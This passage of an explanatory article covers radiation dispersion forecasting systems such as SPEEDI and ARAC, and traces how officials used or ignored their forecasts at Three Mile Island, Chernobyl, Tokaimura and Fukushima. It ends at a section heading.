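# Why authorities ignored or misused automated forecasts during nuclear emergencies

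## What a radiation forecast can and cannot tell officials

Radiation forecasting systems are computer programs that predict where the wind will carry radioactive material from a damaged nuclear plant and what dose people in its path could receive. Governments have built them since the 1970s so that officials can act before a radioactive cloud arrives. Japan had one called SPEEDI, the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Chino's *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* records that SPEEDI produced a new forecast every hour from four o'clock that afternoon. The government decided its evacuation orders without using these forecasts. Official inquiries later disagreed about whether they would have helped, and much of that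 disagreement concerned what such a forecast contains.

### From the reactor to the decision

A dose forecast starts with the source term, which is how much of each radioactive substance the plant releases, when, and from what height. A dispersion model then uses weather and terrain data to compute where the material travels and settles. A further calculation converts the concentrations in the air and on the ground into the dose people would receive from the passing cloud, from material on the ground and from what they inhale. Officials compare that dose with a criterion to decide whether to take a protective action, such as moving people away or telling them to stay indoors.

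Japan began designing SPEEDI after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. One SPEEDI program forecast the local weather, a second calculated the wind field around the plant, and a third computed concentrations and doses. *System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information Network System* (Misawa and Nagamori, 2008) describes how the network collected weather data day and night and sent contour maps over dedicated lines to ministries, local governments and emergency centres near the plants. SPEEDI needed the source term from a second network, the Emergency Response Support System (ERSS), which was designed to estimate the release from plant data and pass the figures to SPEEDI.

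The choice of dispersion model affects the forecast even when the source term and the weather are fixed. *Multi-model ensemble analysis of JRODOS atmospheric dispersion models for nuclear emergency planning* (Ahmed, Schichtel and colleagues, 2026) compared three models that European emergency centres use. A puff model treats the release as a series of expanding clouds that drift on the wind. A particle model follows large numbers of individual particles, each with its own random turbulence. The third model is a hybrid, with puffs centred on moving particles. All three simulated the same severe accident in the same weather, with one start time for each day of 2024. At Borssele, on the flat Dutch coast, the models agreed only close to the plant. At the location where each model most often predicted a dose above the evacuation criterion, the particle model did so in every run and the other two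 did so in 70 to 72% of runs.

Protective actions differ considerably in how disruptive they are and how fast they work. Evacuation takes people out of the area, ideally before the release. Sheltering keeps them indoors with windows and doors shut. In *Actions to Protect the Public in an Emergency due to Severe Conditions* (2013), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international safety standards, treats sheltering as a stopgap of a day at most. Stable iodine tablets fill the thyroid gland with ordinary iodine so that it absorbs less radioactive iodine. WHO's *Iodine thyroid blocking* classes them as an urgent protective action, and they work best when taken before the plume arrives. The slower measures that follow are relocation away from contaminated ground and restrictions on milk, rainwater and local produce.

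International criteria for the urgent measures are expressed in sieverts (Sv), the unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm. The IAEA's *Classification, Assessment and Prognosis During Nuclear Power Plant Emergencies* (2024) gives them as 100 millisieverts (mSv) to the whole body, or 50 mSv to the thyroid, over the first seven days. The thyroid figure is the criterion for stable iodine.

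### How much, when, and which way

An official facing a damaged reactor does not know how much radioactive material will escape, when, or which way the wind will carry it. The amount depends on how badly the fuel overheats and how much the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, holds back. The timing depends on when the containment leaks or bursts, or when operators open a valve. The direction depends on the wind in the hours after the release, and weather services forecast wind every day.

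Control-room staff can foresee damage to the fuel, but in the IAEA's judgement they cannot predict the size or timing of most severe releases. A hydrogen explosion or high pressure may breach the containment, or a valve may fail to close. The exception is deliberate venting, when operators let out gas to relieve pressure, but this usually releases less than a breach would. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, specialists had to estimate the releases from radiation readings taken outside the plants, and were still revising the figures more than a year later.

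Software helps less in estimating a release than one might expect. After foreign governments gave their citizens in Japan differing advice in March 2011, a group of regulators and specialists at the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) wanted to know whether differences in the software behind the advice were the reason. For the NEA's *Benchmarking of Fast-Running Software Tools Used to Model Releases During Nuclear Accidents* (2016), twenty organisations submitted twenty-five tools and ran most of them on up to five invented accidents. They worked from three sets of facts, based on what responders would know at different times. The one-hour set gave the reactor's location and the initiating event. The six-hour set added data on core cooling, and the 24-hour set added the state of the containment.

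With limited information, the tools gave different source terms for the same accident, and two organisations running the same software on the same scenario also got different ones. Some participants assumed from the start that a large release was inevitable and chose their inputs to match. Others assumed no release until the data indicated one, which happened only in the 24-hour data set. An early source term is therefore partly an analyst's opinion about how the accident will develop, even though officials receive it as a number from a computer.

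### A worked example

The simplest dispersion model shows how much the missing number matters. The Gaussian plume formula gives the concentration of a radioactive substance in ground-level air on the plume's centreline, directly downwind of the plant:

C = Q / (π u σy σz) · exp(−H² / 2σz²)

Here C is the concentration in becquerels per cubic metre, where one becquerel (Bq) is one radioactive decay per second. Q is the release rate in becquerels per second, u is the wind speed in metres per second, and H is the height of the release in metres. The plume's spread in metres is σy sideways and σz vertically, and both grow with distance from the plant. The exponential function, exp, lowers the concentration at ground level when the release comes from a tall stack. The formula assumes that the ground reflects all of the material.

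For example, if the release is at ground level, H is zero and the exponential term equals one. The weather is neutral, meaning that the air does not tend to rise or sink on its own, the wind blows at 3 metres per second, and a town lies 10 kilometres downwind. The plume reaches the town in just under an hour. At that distance σy is about 550 metres and σz about 135 metres, so the denominator is roughly 700,000, and each becquerel per second released from the plant adds 1.4 millionths of a becquerel to every cubic metre of the town's air.

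If the wind holds steady throughout, the same arithmetic works for a total release. Suppose the plant releases 10¹⁴ Bq of iodine-131, the radioactive form that collects in the thyroid. An adult who stands outdoors on the centreline for the whole episode, breathing 1.2 cubic metres of air an hour, inhales about 48,000 Bq. The International Commission on Radiological Protection's coefficient for iodine vapour is 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ Sv to the adult thyroid per becquerel inhaled, which gives a thyroid dose of 19 mSv. For iodine attached to fine particles, the coefficient is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which gives 7 mSv.

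| Iodine-131 released | Thyroid dose on the centreline, as vapour | Thyroid dose on the centreline, as particles | Thyroid dose 2 km to the side, as vapour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ Bq | 19 mSv | 7 mSv | 0.025 mSv |
| 10¹⁵ Bq | 190 mSv | 71 mSv | 0.25 mSv |
| 10¹⁶ Bq | 1,900 mSv | 710 mSv | 2.5 mSv |

The dose is proportional to the release. For vapour, it passes the 50 mSv criterion at about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ Bq, near the bottom of the range, so an official who knows only that the release is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ Bq cannot tell whether the town needs stable iodine. Even the top of this range is well below the 3.1 × 10¹⁷ Bq of iodine-131 released over about 50 hours in the severe accident that Ahmed and colleagues modelled. The iodine's chemical form adds a further factor of two or three to the uncertainty, and the NEA lists the modelling of iodine chemistry among the reasons its participants'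 source terms differed.

The same town lies under the plume's centreline whether the release is 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁶ Bq. Knowing which town is useful because the calculated dose falls steeply to either side. As the last column of the table shows, it is more than 700 times lower two kilometres from the centreline, about 11 degrees as seen from the plant. (The sideways fall-off is exp(−y² / 2σy²), where y is the distance from the centreline.) The formula describes an average over time, and a snapshot of an actual plume can look quite different. The summary of the National Academies' *Tracking and Predicting the Atmospheric Dispersion of Hazardous Releases* illustrates this with a pair of images, and recommends that modellers give emergency responders a realistic idea of the uncertainty along with the prediction.

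The wind can change direction within hours, so where a plume goes depends on when the release happens. Chino traces such a change at Fukushima on 15 March 2011, using readings from monitoring posts around the plant. Dose rates began to rise to the south-southwest at seven or eight in the morning. The plume was passing a post to the west-southwest by about eleven and had reached the west-northwest by one in the afternoon. At nine in the evening, a post to the north-northwest recorded an increase. Between the first two positions, the plume turned about 45 degrees in three or four hours. Ten kilometres from the plant, that is nearly 8 kilometres along the arc, or fourteen times σy in the example above. If officials had planned for a release at seven and the containment had held until eleven, they would have protected the wrong towns even with a perfect weather forecast.

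### What officials can have, and when

A dispersion model can run without a source term. In a unit-release forecast, the operator assumes a release of 1 Bq per hour and the model computes the pattern. Dose is proportional to release, so anyone who later learns the true release rate can multiply the whole map by it. Until then, the map shows the direction and relative pattern, but its doses have no practical meaning. Misawa and Nagamori reproduce a sample SPEEDI map for six hours of noble gas at this rate, in the weather of a July day in 2004. The highest dose on it is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ mSv. At the same point, a real release of 10¹⁵ Bq per hour would have produced 0.34 mSv, and a release of 10¹⁷ Bq per hour would have produced 34 mSv. The contour lines would have had the same shape in both cases.

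SPEEDI's hourly forecasts in March 2011 were unit-release forecasts, meaning they assumed a nominal release rather than the actual amount. Chino works at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, whose predecessor designed SPEEDI, and so has some stake in its reputation. Chino nevertheless concedes that the absolute values were "not particularly meaningful" without information on the release, and defends the forecasts for the direction they predicted. The predicted plumes generally passed the right places within a few hours of the right time, judging by readings from the monitoring posts, but the forecasts did badly when the air was almost still.

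The great advantage of such a forecast is that officials can have it before any radiation escapes, but it doesn't predict when a release will start. An hourly series gives one map for each possible starting hour, so officials can see how the threatened direction will change through the day. Until the release starts, they have no firm basis for choosing one map over another. Venting is an exception because operators choose the hour, so a forecast made beforehand can show who will be downwind.

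The American forecasting centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2015) issues its maps in an order that reflects this limit. The first is an automatic plot that requires only the place and time of the release. It marks the area downwind but does not estimate health effects. Staff then check the inputs and add details of the material and the weather. Once field teams send in readings, the centre scales its estimate of the release to match them before issuing maps of health effects based on the measured release. It refines the maps over the following days as more readings arrive.

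Measurements show how much radiation there is, at least where someone takes them. Teams can take them only after a release has begun, and they need instruments, vehicles and passable roads. Planners set operational intervention levels in advance, which are measured radiation values that trigger a protective action. Under the IAEA's timetable, monitoring teams should have a day after a release to find the places that need evacuating, and a week to a month to find the places from which people must relocate. At Fukushima, systematic emergency monitoring began only on 15 March, four days into the accident.

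Officials can still base their decisions on conditions at the plant. An emergency action level is a condition, such as a falling water level or a loss of cooling, that triggers a protective action before anyone has measured a release. In the IAEA's model timetable, the shift supervisor declares a general emergency within 15 minutes of detecting the event and notifies the authorities outside the plant within 30. Those authorities start warning the public within 45 minutes, and people begin to take protective action within the hour. The method needs no source term, wind forecast or plume calculation, but it can work only if officials have agreed on the triggers and the zones long before an emergency.

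Plant conditions give little indication of which way a release will travel, so the IAEA's approach is to protect people all round the plant, first those within 3 to 5 kilometres, then those out to 15 or 30. It concludes that dose projections "cannot be effectively used" for urgent decisions, given how little anyone knows about the release at that stage. It does allow officials to use the projected wind direction to help decide who leaves first when the roads cannot carry everyone at once, and where to send the first monitoring teams after a release. Any model result should come with a plain-language warning that it is very uncertain.

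Chino draws a different lesson from the same accident. There was no organised monitoring for four days, so SPEEDI was the only timely information of its kind. Chino argues that officials should use such forecasts to time sheltering, evacuation and iodine tablets until measurements arrive, correcting the forecasts against whatever readings exist. Chino and the IAEA agree that the forecast dose is unusable without a source term and that wind direction is useful. They disagree about whether officials can safely leave people in place on the basis of a forecast direction. The IAEA's position is stronger where a release may last for days and the wind may turn. Chino's is stronger for people beyond the planned zones, for whom no automatic order exists, and for releases whose timing the operators control.

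### Harm from exposure and harm from evacuation

This matters mainly because evacuation itself does harm. Otherwise, officials could clear a wide circle at the first alarm. But the IAEA warns that in the most severe accidents, unprotected people within about 2 to 5 kilometres could suffer injury or death within hours, and cancer rates could rise among those within 15 to 30 kilometres. Patches of heavy contamination can form 50 to 100 kilometres away. Delay is also dangerous, because the most effective protective measures have to begin before the plume arrives.

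But evacuation has also killed people. The IAEA counts "unsafe evacuations that have caused deaths" among the mistakes of past emergencies, and it advises against moving hospital patients or care-home residents until staff can do so safely. According to its 2024 guidance, evacuation can also cause road accidents, severe stress and casualties among vulnerable people, and it is more dangerous at night or in bad weather. People caught on the road when the plume passes are also less protected than they would have been inside a solid building.

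The IAEA therefore asks assessors to describe a release by when it will start, how long it will last and how much it will contain. As a rough guide, it treats a release as imminent if it will start within about ten hours of the recommendation to act, because national experts thought an evacuation could well take that long to organise. It calls a release short if it will be over in about eight hours, the length of a night. If a release is both imminent and short, evacuation may not be justified, especially of hospitals, nursing homes and schools. A longer release strengthens the case for a wide evacuation, because the wind may change during it. The urgent measures that plant conditions have already triggered must go ahead while the assessors work.

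Officials cannot answer any of those three questions from a unit-release map. In the worked example, the managers of a nursing home in the town would receive the same map whether the coming release was 10¹⁴ Bq or 10¹⁶ Bq. If they evacuated before the smaller release, they would be putting frail residents on buses to avoid a thyroid dose of 19 mSv, well below the criterion even for handing out iodine tablets. With the larger release, residents left without shelter or iodine could receive a hundred times that dose.

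## Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Tokaimura, 1979 to 1999

At Three Mile Island, American officials acted on a dose figure without knowing how much radioactive material was escaping. The plant is on a river island near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Its second reactor lost cooling early on 28 March 1979 and about half of the fuel melted, though nobody knew this at the time. On the morning of 30 March, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advised the state to evacuate people up to ten miles downwind. The NRC's chairman withdrew the advice about an hour later. The Kemeny Commission, a presidential inquiry, reconstructed the episode in *The Need for Change* (1979).

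### The evacuation advice of 30 March 1979

Shortly after seven that morning, an operations supervisor, James Floyd, decided to relieve the pressure in a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system by venting its gas into storage tanks. Floyd knew that the pipework leaked and that some radioactive gas would escape, so the plant sent up a helicopter to take readings. At 8:01 its crew measured 1,200 millirem per hour about 130 feet above the vent stack. (The millirem is an older American unit, and 1,200 of them make 12 mSv.)

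Managers at NRC headquarters in Bethesda, Maryland, were worried by a report that the storage tanks were full, in which case a relief valve would open and gas would escape continuously. Lake Barrett, a section leader, had estimated the release rate. Asked what that would mean for people outside the plant, he did some quick arithmetic and answered 1,200 millirem per hour at ground level. Barrett testified that within about fifteen seconds, the room received word of a 1,200 millirem reading at the plant.

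| | Barrett's calculation | The helicopter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Ground level, outside the plant | About 130 feet above the vent stack |
| Source of the gas | Full storage tanks, through a relief valve | Leaks while operators vented another tank |
| Duration | As long as the valve stayed open | A short, deliberate operation |

The managers did not ask the plant where the reading came from. They took it as confirmation and decided to recommend an evacuation. At about 9:15 Harold "Doc" Collins, who dealt with the states on emergency planning, telephoned the head of Pennsylvania's emergency agency.

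The helicopter reading could not confirm Barrett's calculation, because the two described different places and different releases. The match should have counted against Barrett's figure, since gas thins out as it travels. In neutral weather, the plume formula gives a concentration roughly sixty times lower one kilometre from a ground-level release than at 100 metres. Dose rates fall less steeply because gamma rays reach a detector from all over the cloud, but they still fall. If people outside the plant had been receiving 1,200 millirem per hour, a helicopter just above the stack should have measured far more.

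Thomas Gerusky, who ran the state's radiation bureau and was in touch with the plant, saw no need to evacuate. By then a county emergency director had already warned on local radio that an evacuation might be coming. Just after ten, Governor Richard Thornburgh reached the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who said that no evacuation was necessary and suggested that people within five miles downwind stay indoors for half an hour. Thornburgh advised everyone within ten miles to stay indoors. Around midday, after speaking with Hendrie again, he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, this time because of uncertainty about the reactor.

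Far more people left than that advice covered. From a telephone survey, the NRC estimated that about 144,000 people within 15 miles evacuated. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the most exposed person outside the plant received 70 millirem during the whole accident, the same dose as three and a half minutes at Barrett's rate. The commission found that the main health effect was mental stress.

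### The forecasts from Livermore

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California already had its forecasting centre, the Atmospheric Release Advisory Capability (ARAC). *Origins of ARAC* (Knox, 2002) traces it to 1973, when Rudy Engelmann, a federal research manager, asked the laboratory's atmospheric scientists whether they could combine wind models, dispersion models, weather data and dose data in one system. They received $50,000 for a feasibility study.

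In the play, an assessment team faces a release of unknown size and height. It compares a unit-release forecast with measurements taken downwind to estimate the actual release hour by hour. It can then estimate exposure in places where nobody has taken measurements. Suppose the model predicts 10⁻⁶ curies per cubic metre at a crossroads for every curie (3.7 × 10¹⁰ Bq) released per second, and a field team measures 10⁻⁷ there. The plant is then releasing about a tenth of a curie per second, and the team can scale the rest of the map to match. So ARAC's founders expected from the start to have no source term, and planned to estimate one from measurements.

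After the accident, the NRC set up its own inquiry under the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. An investigator from the inquiry visited Livermore in August 1979 to find out what ARAC had sent and to whom. The resulting memorandum, *Meeting with Lawrence Livermore Laboratory (LLL) Officials on Atmospheric Release Advisory Capability* (Lynch, 1979), records that the Department of Energy called in ARAC at 11:20 a.m. Pennsylvania time on 28 March, more than seven hours after the accident began. ARAC sent the department a first, simple plume calculation at about one o'clock. It faxed its map to the NRC's operations centre soon after four, but the fax machines were incompatible and the map did not arrive until about six.

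The NRC's headquarters therefore had an ARAC map some 39 hours before Collins made the call. Collins had known of ARAC in general terms since 1975 or 1976. Lynch does not record whether anyone looked at the map on Friday morning, and by then it would have been out of date. Livermore made no full model runs overnight because nobody considered them urgent, and the first run Lynch lists for 30 March was at 11 a.m. Pennsylvania time. The NRC regional office responsible for the plant received its first map at 8:15 that evening. The other recipients were offices of the Department of Energy, the Federal Aviation Administration and EG&G, the contractor that flew the measuring aircraft. Neither the governor nor the state's emergency agency is on the list, although the department's post in Harrisburg could have passed the maps on.

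ARAC assumed a release of one curie per second. One of its two maps showed relative concentration as a scatter of dots, without units. The other gave concentration per unit released, in seconds per cubic metre, which means little to non-specialists. The model divided the area into squares two kilometres across and underestimated concentrations within two squares of the plant, so the staff used the simple plume formula there. ARAC had no written procedures for the people receiving the maps and relied on reports and on briefings lasting two or three days.

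A current map might have helped Barrett check the arithmetic, and it would have shown who was downwind. But the NRC needed to telephone the control room to find out whether the storage tanks were full and where the helicopter had been.

ARAC did better at guiding measurements. Aircraft crews found that the plume's position and extent roughly matched the maps. The staff told Lynch that they could not show how accurate the concentrations were without a source term. A Department of Energy history that Knox quotes credits the computer with directing ground teams within five minutes. The service appears slower in Livermore's own log, where maps typically reached Harrisburg 55 to 60 minutes after the weather data came in. The first full run arrived 55 minutes after the hour it was meant to describe, and a later one arrived 34 minutes before its hour. The centre supplied the department's commander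 at the scene with assessments for 20 days, according to the laboratory's account in *Utilization of the atmospheric release advisory capability (ARAC) services*.

The NRC then tested an ARAC terminal at its operations centre. Rosen's *ARAC Testing for Potential Nuclear Regulatory Commission Meteorological Staff Use* describes training sessions in 1980 and two days of field tests in Idaho in July 1981. The staff learned to work the terminal and read its maps, though ageing hardware kept breaking down. Livermore's staff had until then decided what to send, and had sent a great deal. Livermore concluded that the next system should let users request what they needed. The NRC's 1980 planning rules required plants to have emergency action levels and a planning zone of about ten miles, so that a first decision would not have to wait for a dose calculation.

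### Chernobyl

Soviet officials ordered their first evacuation after Chernobyl without relying on a dispersion forecast. The reactor exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, three kilometres from Pripyat, a town of about 49,000 people. A government commission under Boris Shcherbina arrived that evening. Soviet rules permitted evacuation if people were likely to receive 250 mSv and required it at 750 mSv, and readings in the town did not yet indicate doses that high. Valery Legasov, a chemist on the commission, later recalled that the physicists expected the reactor to get worse and pressed for evacuation anyway. Shcherbina agreed late that night. The buses left on the afternoon of 27 April, about 36 hours after the explosion.

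The physicists had, in effect, made a forecast about the plant. The Soviet weather service also calculated where the air was going and sent up survey aircraft, but there is little record of how its work affected decisions in the first days. The commission did not decide to evacuate the rest of a 30-kilometre zone until 2 May. Many places outside the zone received late warnings about milk or none at all. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people exposed as children or adolescents, and the UN's scientific committee on radiation attributes a substantial share of them to contaminated milk.

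Other governments learned of the Chernobyl accident from their own instruments. On the morning of 28 April, alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, and Swedish meteorologists traced the air back towards the western Soviet Union. Moscow announced the accident that evening. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says its centre predicted the spread of radioactivity across Europe and Asia. Foreign modellers could tell where the cloud was heading without release figures from the plant, but each government had to decide what the forecasts meant for its own population.

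In France, that question ended up in court. The state's radiation protection service, the SCPRI, measured the fallout and advised ministers and the public, and its director, Pierre Pellerin, became the official voice on the accident. On 30 April, a television weather bulletin showed a stop sign on France's eastern border and forecast that high pressure would keep the cloud away for the next few days. By 1 May, radioactive air lay over eastern France. The SCPRI acknowledged that radioactivity had increased but said it posed no danger to health. On 6 May, the agriculture ministry falsely announced that France's distance from Chernobyl had spared its territory entirely. Several neighbouring countries had meanwhile restricted fresh milk or vegetables.

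In 2001 a group of thyroid patients, their association and CRIIRAD, an independent radiation laboratory founded after the accident, filed a criminal complaint. They argued that the authorities had known of the contamination and played it down, depriving people of the chance to avoid contaminated food. In 2006 an investigating judge placed Pellerin under formal investigation for aggravated deception. Pellerin argued that the SCPRI had never claimed the cloud stopped at the border, and that it had reported the rise in radioactivity and correctly judged the doses too low to justify restrictions.

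The Paris appeal court dismissed the case in September 2011, and France's highest criminal court upheld the dismissal in November 2012. The courts held that nobody could establish, on current scientific knowledge, that the fallout had caused the patients' illnesses. The rulings did not settle whether the public had received an honest account. A related libel case came closer to that issue. French courts had convicted the politician Noël Mamère for saying on television in 1999 that Pellerin had kept telling the French that the cloud had not crossed the border. In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the conviction violated Mamère's freedom of expression.

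The SCPRI had measurements within days, and the French dispute was over how officials described them, so better software would not have prevented it. The weather bulletin was wrong, though, and the dispute is often retold as a failed forecast.

Better software was nevertheless one of the main European responses. In 1986, neighbouring countries had used different models, dose limits and food rules, and people on either side of a border received contradictory advice. Around 1990 the European Commission began funding a common system, RODOS (real-time online decision support). The research centre at Karlsruhe in Germany coordinated the work, and institutes from eastern and western Europe took part, including some in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. RODOS was more ambitious than ARAC had been in 1979, because it was meant not only to forecast doses but also to compare what evacuation, sheltering,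 iodine tablets and food bans would each achieve and cost. The dispersion models that Ahmed and colleagues compared are part of its present version. However, calculating how much dose an evacuation would avert still requires an estimate of the release, so RODOS made more of the decision depend on the figure officials were least likely to have.

### Tokaimura

Japan's first nuclear evacuation took place at a small fuel plant in the village of Tokaimura, north-east of Tokyo. On the morning of 30 September 1999, workers at the company JCO poured too much enriched uranium solution into a tank and set off a nuclear chain reaction, which continued on and off for about 20 hours. Two of the workers died of radiation exposure.

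JCO told the village about the accident and the radiation readings at the edge of its site, and asked it to evacuate nearby residents. At 3 p.m., the village's mayor, Tatsuya Murakami, ordered about 160 people living within 350 metres to leave, without waiting for the prefecture or the national government. At 10:30 that night, the prefecture's governor advised some 310,000 people within ten kilometres to stay indoors.

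Little is recorded about what SPEEDI produced that afternoon, and no published account shows that Murakami used its maps in making his decision. Misawa and Nagamori explain that until the accident the system covered only nuclear power stations and reprocessing plants, so it was not set up for a plant of this kind. It would also have been the wrong tool for the people living closest, because most of their dose came straight from the tank as neutrons and gamma rays, which weaken with distance in every direction regardless of the wind. The right evacuation zone was therefore a circle around the plant, which Murakami could set without a computer forecast.

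Dispersion forecasts were more relevant to the gas that escaped. *National Multi-agency Support for Airborne Hazard Prediction* (Nasstrom, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2005) lists Tokaimura among the accidents in which Livermore used field measurements to estimate a release and correct its predictions. The paper does not include when Livermore did this for Tokaimura or who received the results.

### The system Japan built afterwards

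Murakami had acted on little more than a telephone call, some readings and local judgement. Japan's government concluded that it should take charge in the next emergency. Parliament passed a special law on nuclear emergencies in December 1999, and it took effect in June 2000. Under the law, the prime minister declares a nuclear emergency and heads a response headquarters in the official residence. A local headquarters, also led by the national government, works from an "off-site centre" near the plant. The government designated 22 of these centres.

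SPEEDI grew along with this structure. By Misawa and Nagamori's count, the number of sites it covered rose from 34 to 43 with the addition of research reactors and fuel plants, and every off-site centre received a terminal. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization ran ERSS and was to send the resulting source term to the Nuclear Safety Technology Center in Tokyo, which would run SPEEDI on an order from the science ministry. Officials would then use SPEEDI's maps to draw the zones, and the prime minister would instruct people to leave or shelter.

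To keep the computers running, the engineers installed two control servers, two computing servers and four machines for drawing maps. From 2005, national and local officials could also enter their own assumptions at a terminal and run a forecast. But the duplicate servers protected only against hardware failures, and in 2011 the plant data for ERSS went missing.

Under the government's emergency manual of 2000, SPEEDI output was "basic information when deciding on protective measures such as evacuation of residents", as quoted in the Science Council of Japan's *Proposals from Academia for More Resilient Nuclear Disaster Countermeasures* (2023). Officials were to consider it together with emergency radiation measurements. Under a monitoring guideline that Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission revised in 2008, operators were to run SPEEDI with a unit release or a preset figure if the size of the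 release was unknown, as was likely at first. Officials were to use the result to plan where to measure.

The manual made SPEEDI a basis for evacuation, but the guideline made unit-release maps, the only kind likely to exist in the first hours, a basis for sending out monitoring teams. An official with such a map could cite the manual to use it for evacuation, or the guideline to wait for better information before deciding.

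In 2006 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission considered following the IAEA's approach, which did not depend on forecasts. Under this approach, people close to a plant leave as soon as its condition becomes serious enough. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which regulated the power stations, objected that the change would alarm the public, and the commission did not adopt the automatic evacuation zone.

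The government held a national drill almost every year from 2000, at a different plant each time. Participants practised the sequence in the manual: the plant reported trouble, ERSS supplied a release estimate, SPEEDI produced a map, officials marked out an area, and a few residents boarded buses. Staff learned the order of the steps and what a finished map looked like. They also learned to expect that the map would show a real dose and arrive in time to be useful.

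The independent commission that Japan's parliament set up after Fukushima called the drills superficial. It found that participants had not gained a working understanding of SPEEDI or radiation monitoring, and that planners had avoided severe accidents and combined disasters. A drill with no plant data and dead telephone lines would have forced officials to decide what to do with a unit-release map. In 2010, Niigata prefecture proposed a drill that combined an earthquake with a nuclear accident. An earthquake had damaged a nuclear plant there three years earlier. The regulator advised against the proposal, again for fear of causing alarm, and the prefecture replaced the earthquake with heavy snow.

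In October 2010 the national drill simulated a loss of cooling at the Hamaoka plant, on the coast south-west of Tokyo. Prime Minister Naoto Kan led the response headquarters and declared the mock emergency. When a member of parliament raised the exercise in April 2011, a month after the Fukushima accident began, Kan did not remember the details.

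## What Japan's system forecast from 11 to 16 March 2011, and the evacuation orders given without it

In Japan's national drills, officials chose protective actions based on the doses SPEEDI calculated. According to a 2012 presentation to NERIS, a European platform for nuclear emergency planning, the government instead based its Fukushima orders to evacuate or stay indoors on conditions inside the plant. The dose calculation had already failed at its first step because no plant data were reaching ERSS.

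### The missing source term

Japan's cabinet appointed a committee of inquiry in 2011 under the engineer Yotaro Hatamura. A chapter of its final report (2012), *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, traced the fault. A server in a quake-resistant building at the plant collected readings from the reactors. The data then had to pass through a relay device (a media converter) in the safety inspectors' room of the training building, before a dedicated government line carried them through the off-site centre to the ERSS computer.

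The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March, and the converter lost power a minute later. It normally ran on electricity from Unit 1 or, when that reactor was off, from power lines outside the plant. Both sources failed, and the training building had no emergency generator.

A backup battery could have taken over, but nobody had connected the converter to it. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, had tried to install the converter in November 2010, but it had made a mistake about the location, and the supply cable was too short to reach the battery. TEPCO had still not finished the job when the earthquake struck four months later. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, which ran ERSS, knew the connection was unfinished but did not check whether TEPCO had completed it.

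TEPCO's plants used to send their data through the company's head office. After the 2007 earthquake in Niigata and a fire at its plant there, TEPCO connected each plant directly to the government line, so that a fault at head office could not cut off all of them at once. At Fukushima Daiichi, the line came in at the inspectors' room, which is why the converter was there. The plant's feed then depended on this one device, which had no emergency power.

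The inquiry concluded that fixing one fault would not have kept the feed running. The battery might have lasted only about two hours. A generator would have kept the converter running for longer, but the government line failed that afternoon for reasons unrelated to the converter. It failed at 16:43 according to the report's text and 16:34 according to its diagram. The inquiry noted in the chapter of the same title in its interim report (2011) that the equipment at Fukushima Daini, a second TEPCO plant to the south, survived the earthquake and was still transmitting. That plant's data also stopped reaching ERSS when the line went down.

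Even with a longer cable, ERSS would have received less than two hours of data from Fukushima Daiichi, all of it from well before the release. *Lessons Learned from the Initial Response to Nuclear Disaster caused by Fukushima* (Urabe, 2021) dates the first rise in radiation at the plant's boundary to about 4 a.m. on 12 March, about 13 hours after the earthquake.

### What SPEEDI produced without it

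The science ministry told the Nuclear Safety Technology Center to switch SPEEDI to emergency mode at 16:40, within minutes of the line's failure. The centre did so at 16:49, and its forecasts started from the weather at 16:00. It had no source term, so it ran unit-release forecasts, as the monitoring guideline advised. Each hourly run produced maps of the wind, the concentration of radioactive iodine in the air, and the dose rate from noble gases.

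According to Chino, the maps covered a square 25 kilometres on a side and showed the forecast for about two hours ahead. A map of that size, centred on the plant, extends 12.5 kilometres to the north, south, east and west, and about 18 kilometres to the corners. Officials could see which way the plume was heading, but they would have had to extend it by eye to judge who would be under it at 20 or 30 kilometres. They also could not use a morning forecast to see where the wind would blow in the afternoon. The centre did not enlarge the maps to 100 by 100 kilometres and extend the forecast to three hours until eight in the morning on 16 March.

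Government agencies also ordered runs based on their own assumptions about the release. The inquiry counted 45 ordered by the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency between 11 and 15 March, 38 by the science ministry between 12 and 16 March, and one by the Nuclear Safety Commission. Some of these made up for the short range of the hourly series. Chino gives the delivery times of four of them.

The safety agency's emergency centre in Tokyo had a forecast by 13:42 on 12 March. TEPCO was about to vent Unit 1, and the agency wanted to know who would be downwind if the release began at 14:00. The gas probably escaped about half an hour later, so the predicted plume may have been a little too far south. It still pointed towards Kamihatori, a district 5.6 kilometres north-west of the plant, where a monitoring post recorded 1,590 microsieverts (µSv) per hour at 15:00. (A microsievert is a thousandth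 of a millisievert.) Kamihatori was already inside the evacuation zone, but people were still leaving. Eighteen minutes' warning would have been too short to organise more buses, though perhaps enough to tell people to get indoors until the plume had passed.

A hydrogen explosion wrecked the Unit 1 reactor building at 15:36 that afternoon. The agency had a forecast of its effects by 16:49, but for unknown reasons the release was set to start at 17:00, almost an hour and a half after the explosion. Even so, the map showed the plume heading towards Namie and Minamisoma, north of the plant. Dose rates rose in the direction of Namie at about 17:00 and around Minamisoma between 19:00 and 20:00.

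Two more runs followed early on 15 March. At 02:32 the off-site centre received a 24-hour forecast for planning measurements. It showed doses rising south of the plant from dawn until late morning and to the north-west in the evening. At about 06:00, staff at the plant heard what sounded like an explosion, and the agency asked for a run that assumed part of Unit 2's containment had failed. By 06:51 the agency had a map of where iodine would settle over the 24 hours from 09:00, which also showed contamination to the north-west.

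### The orders of 11 to 15 March

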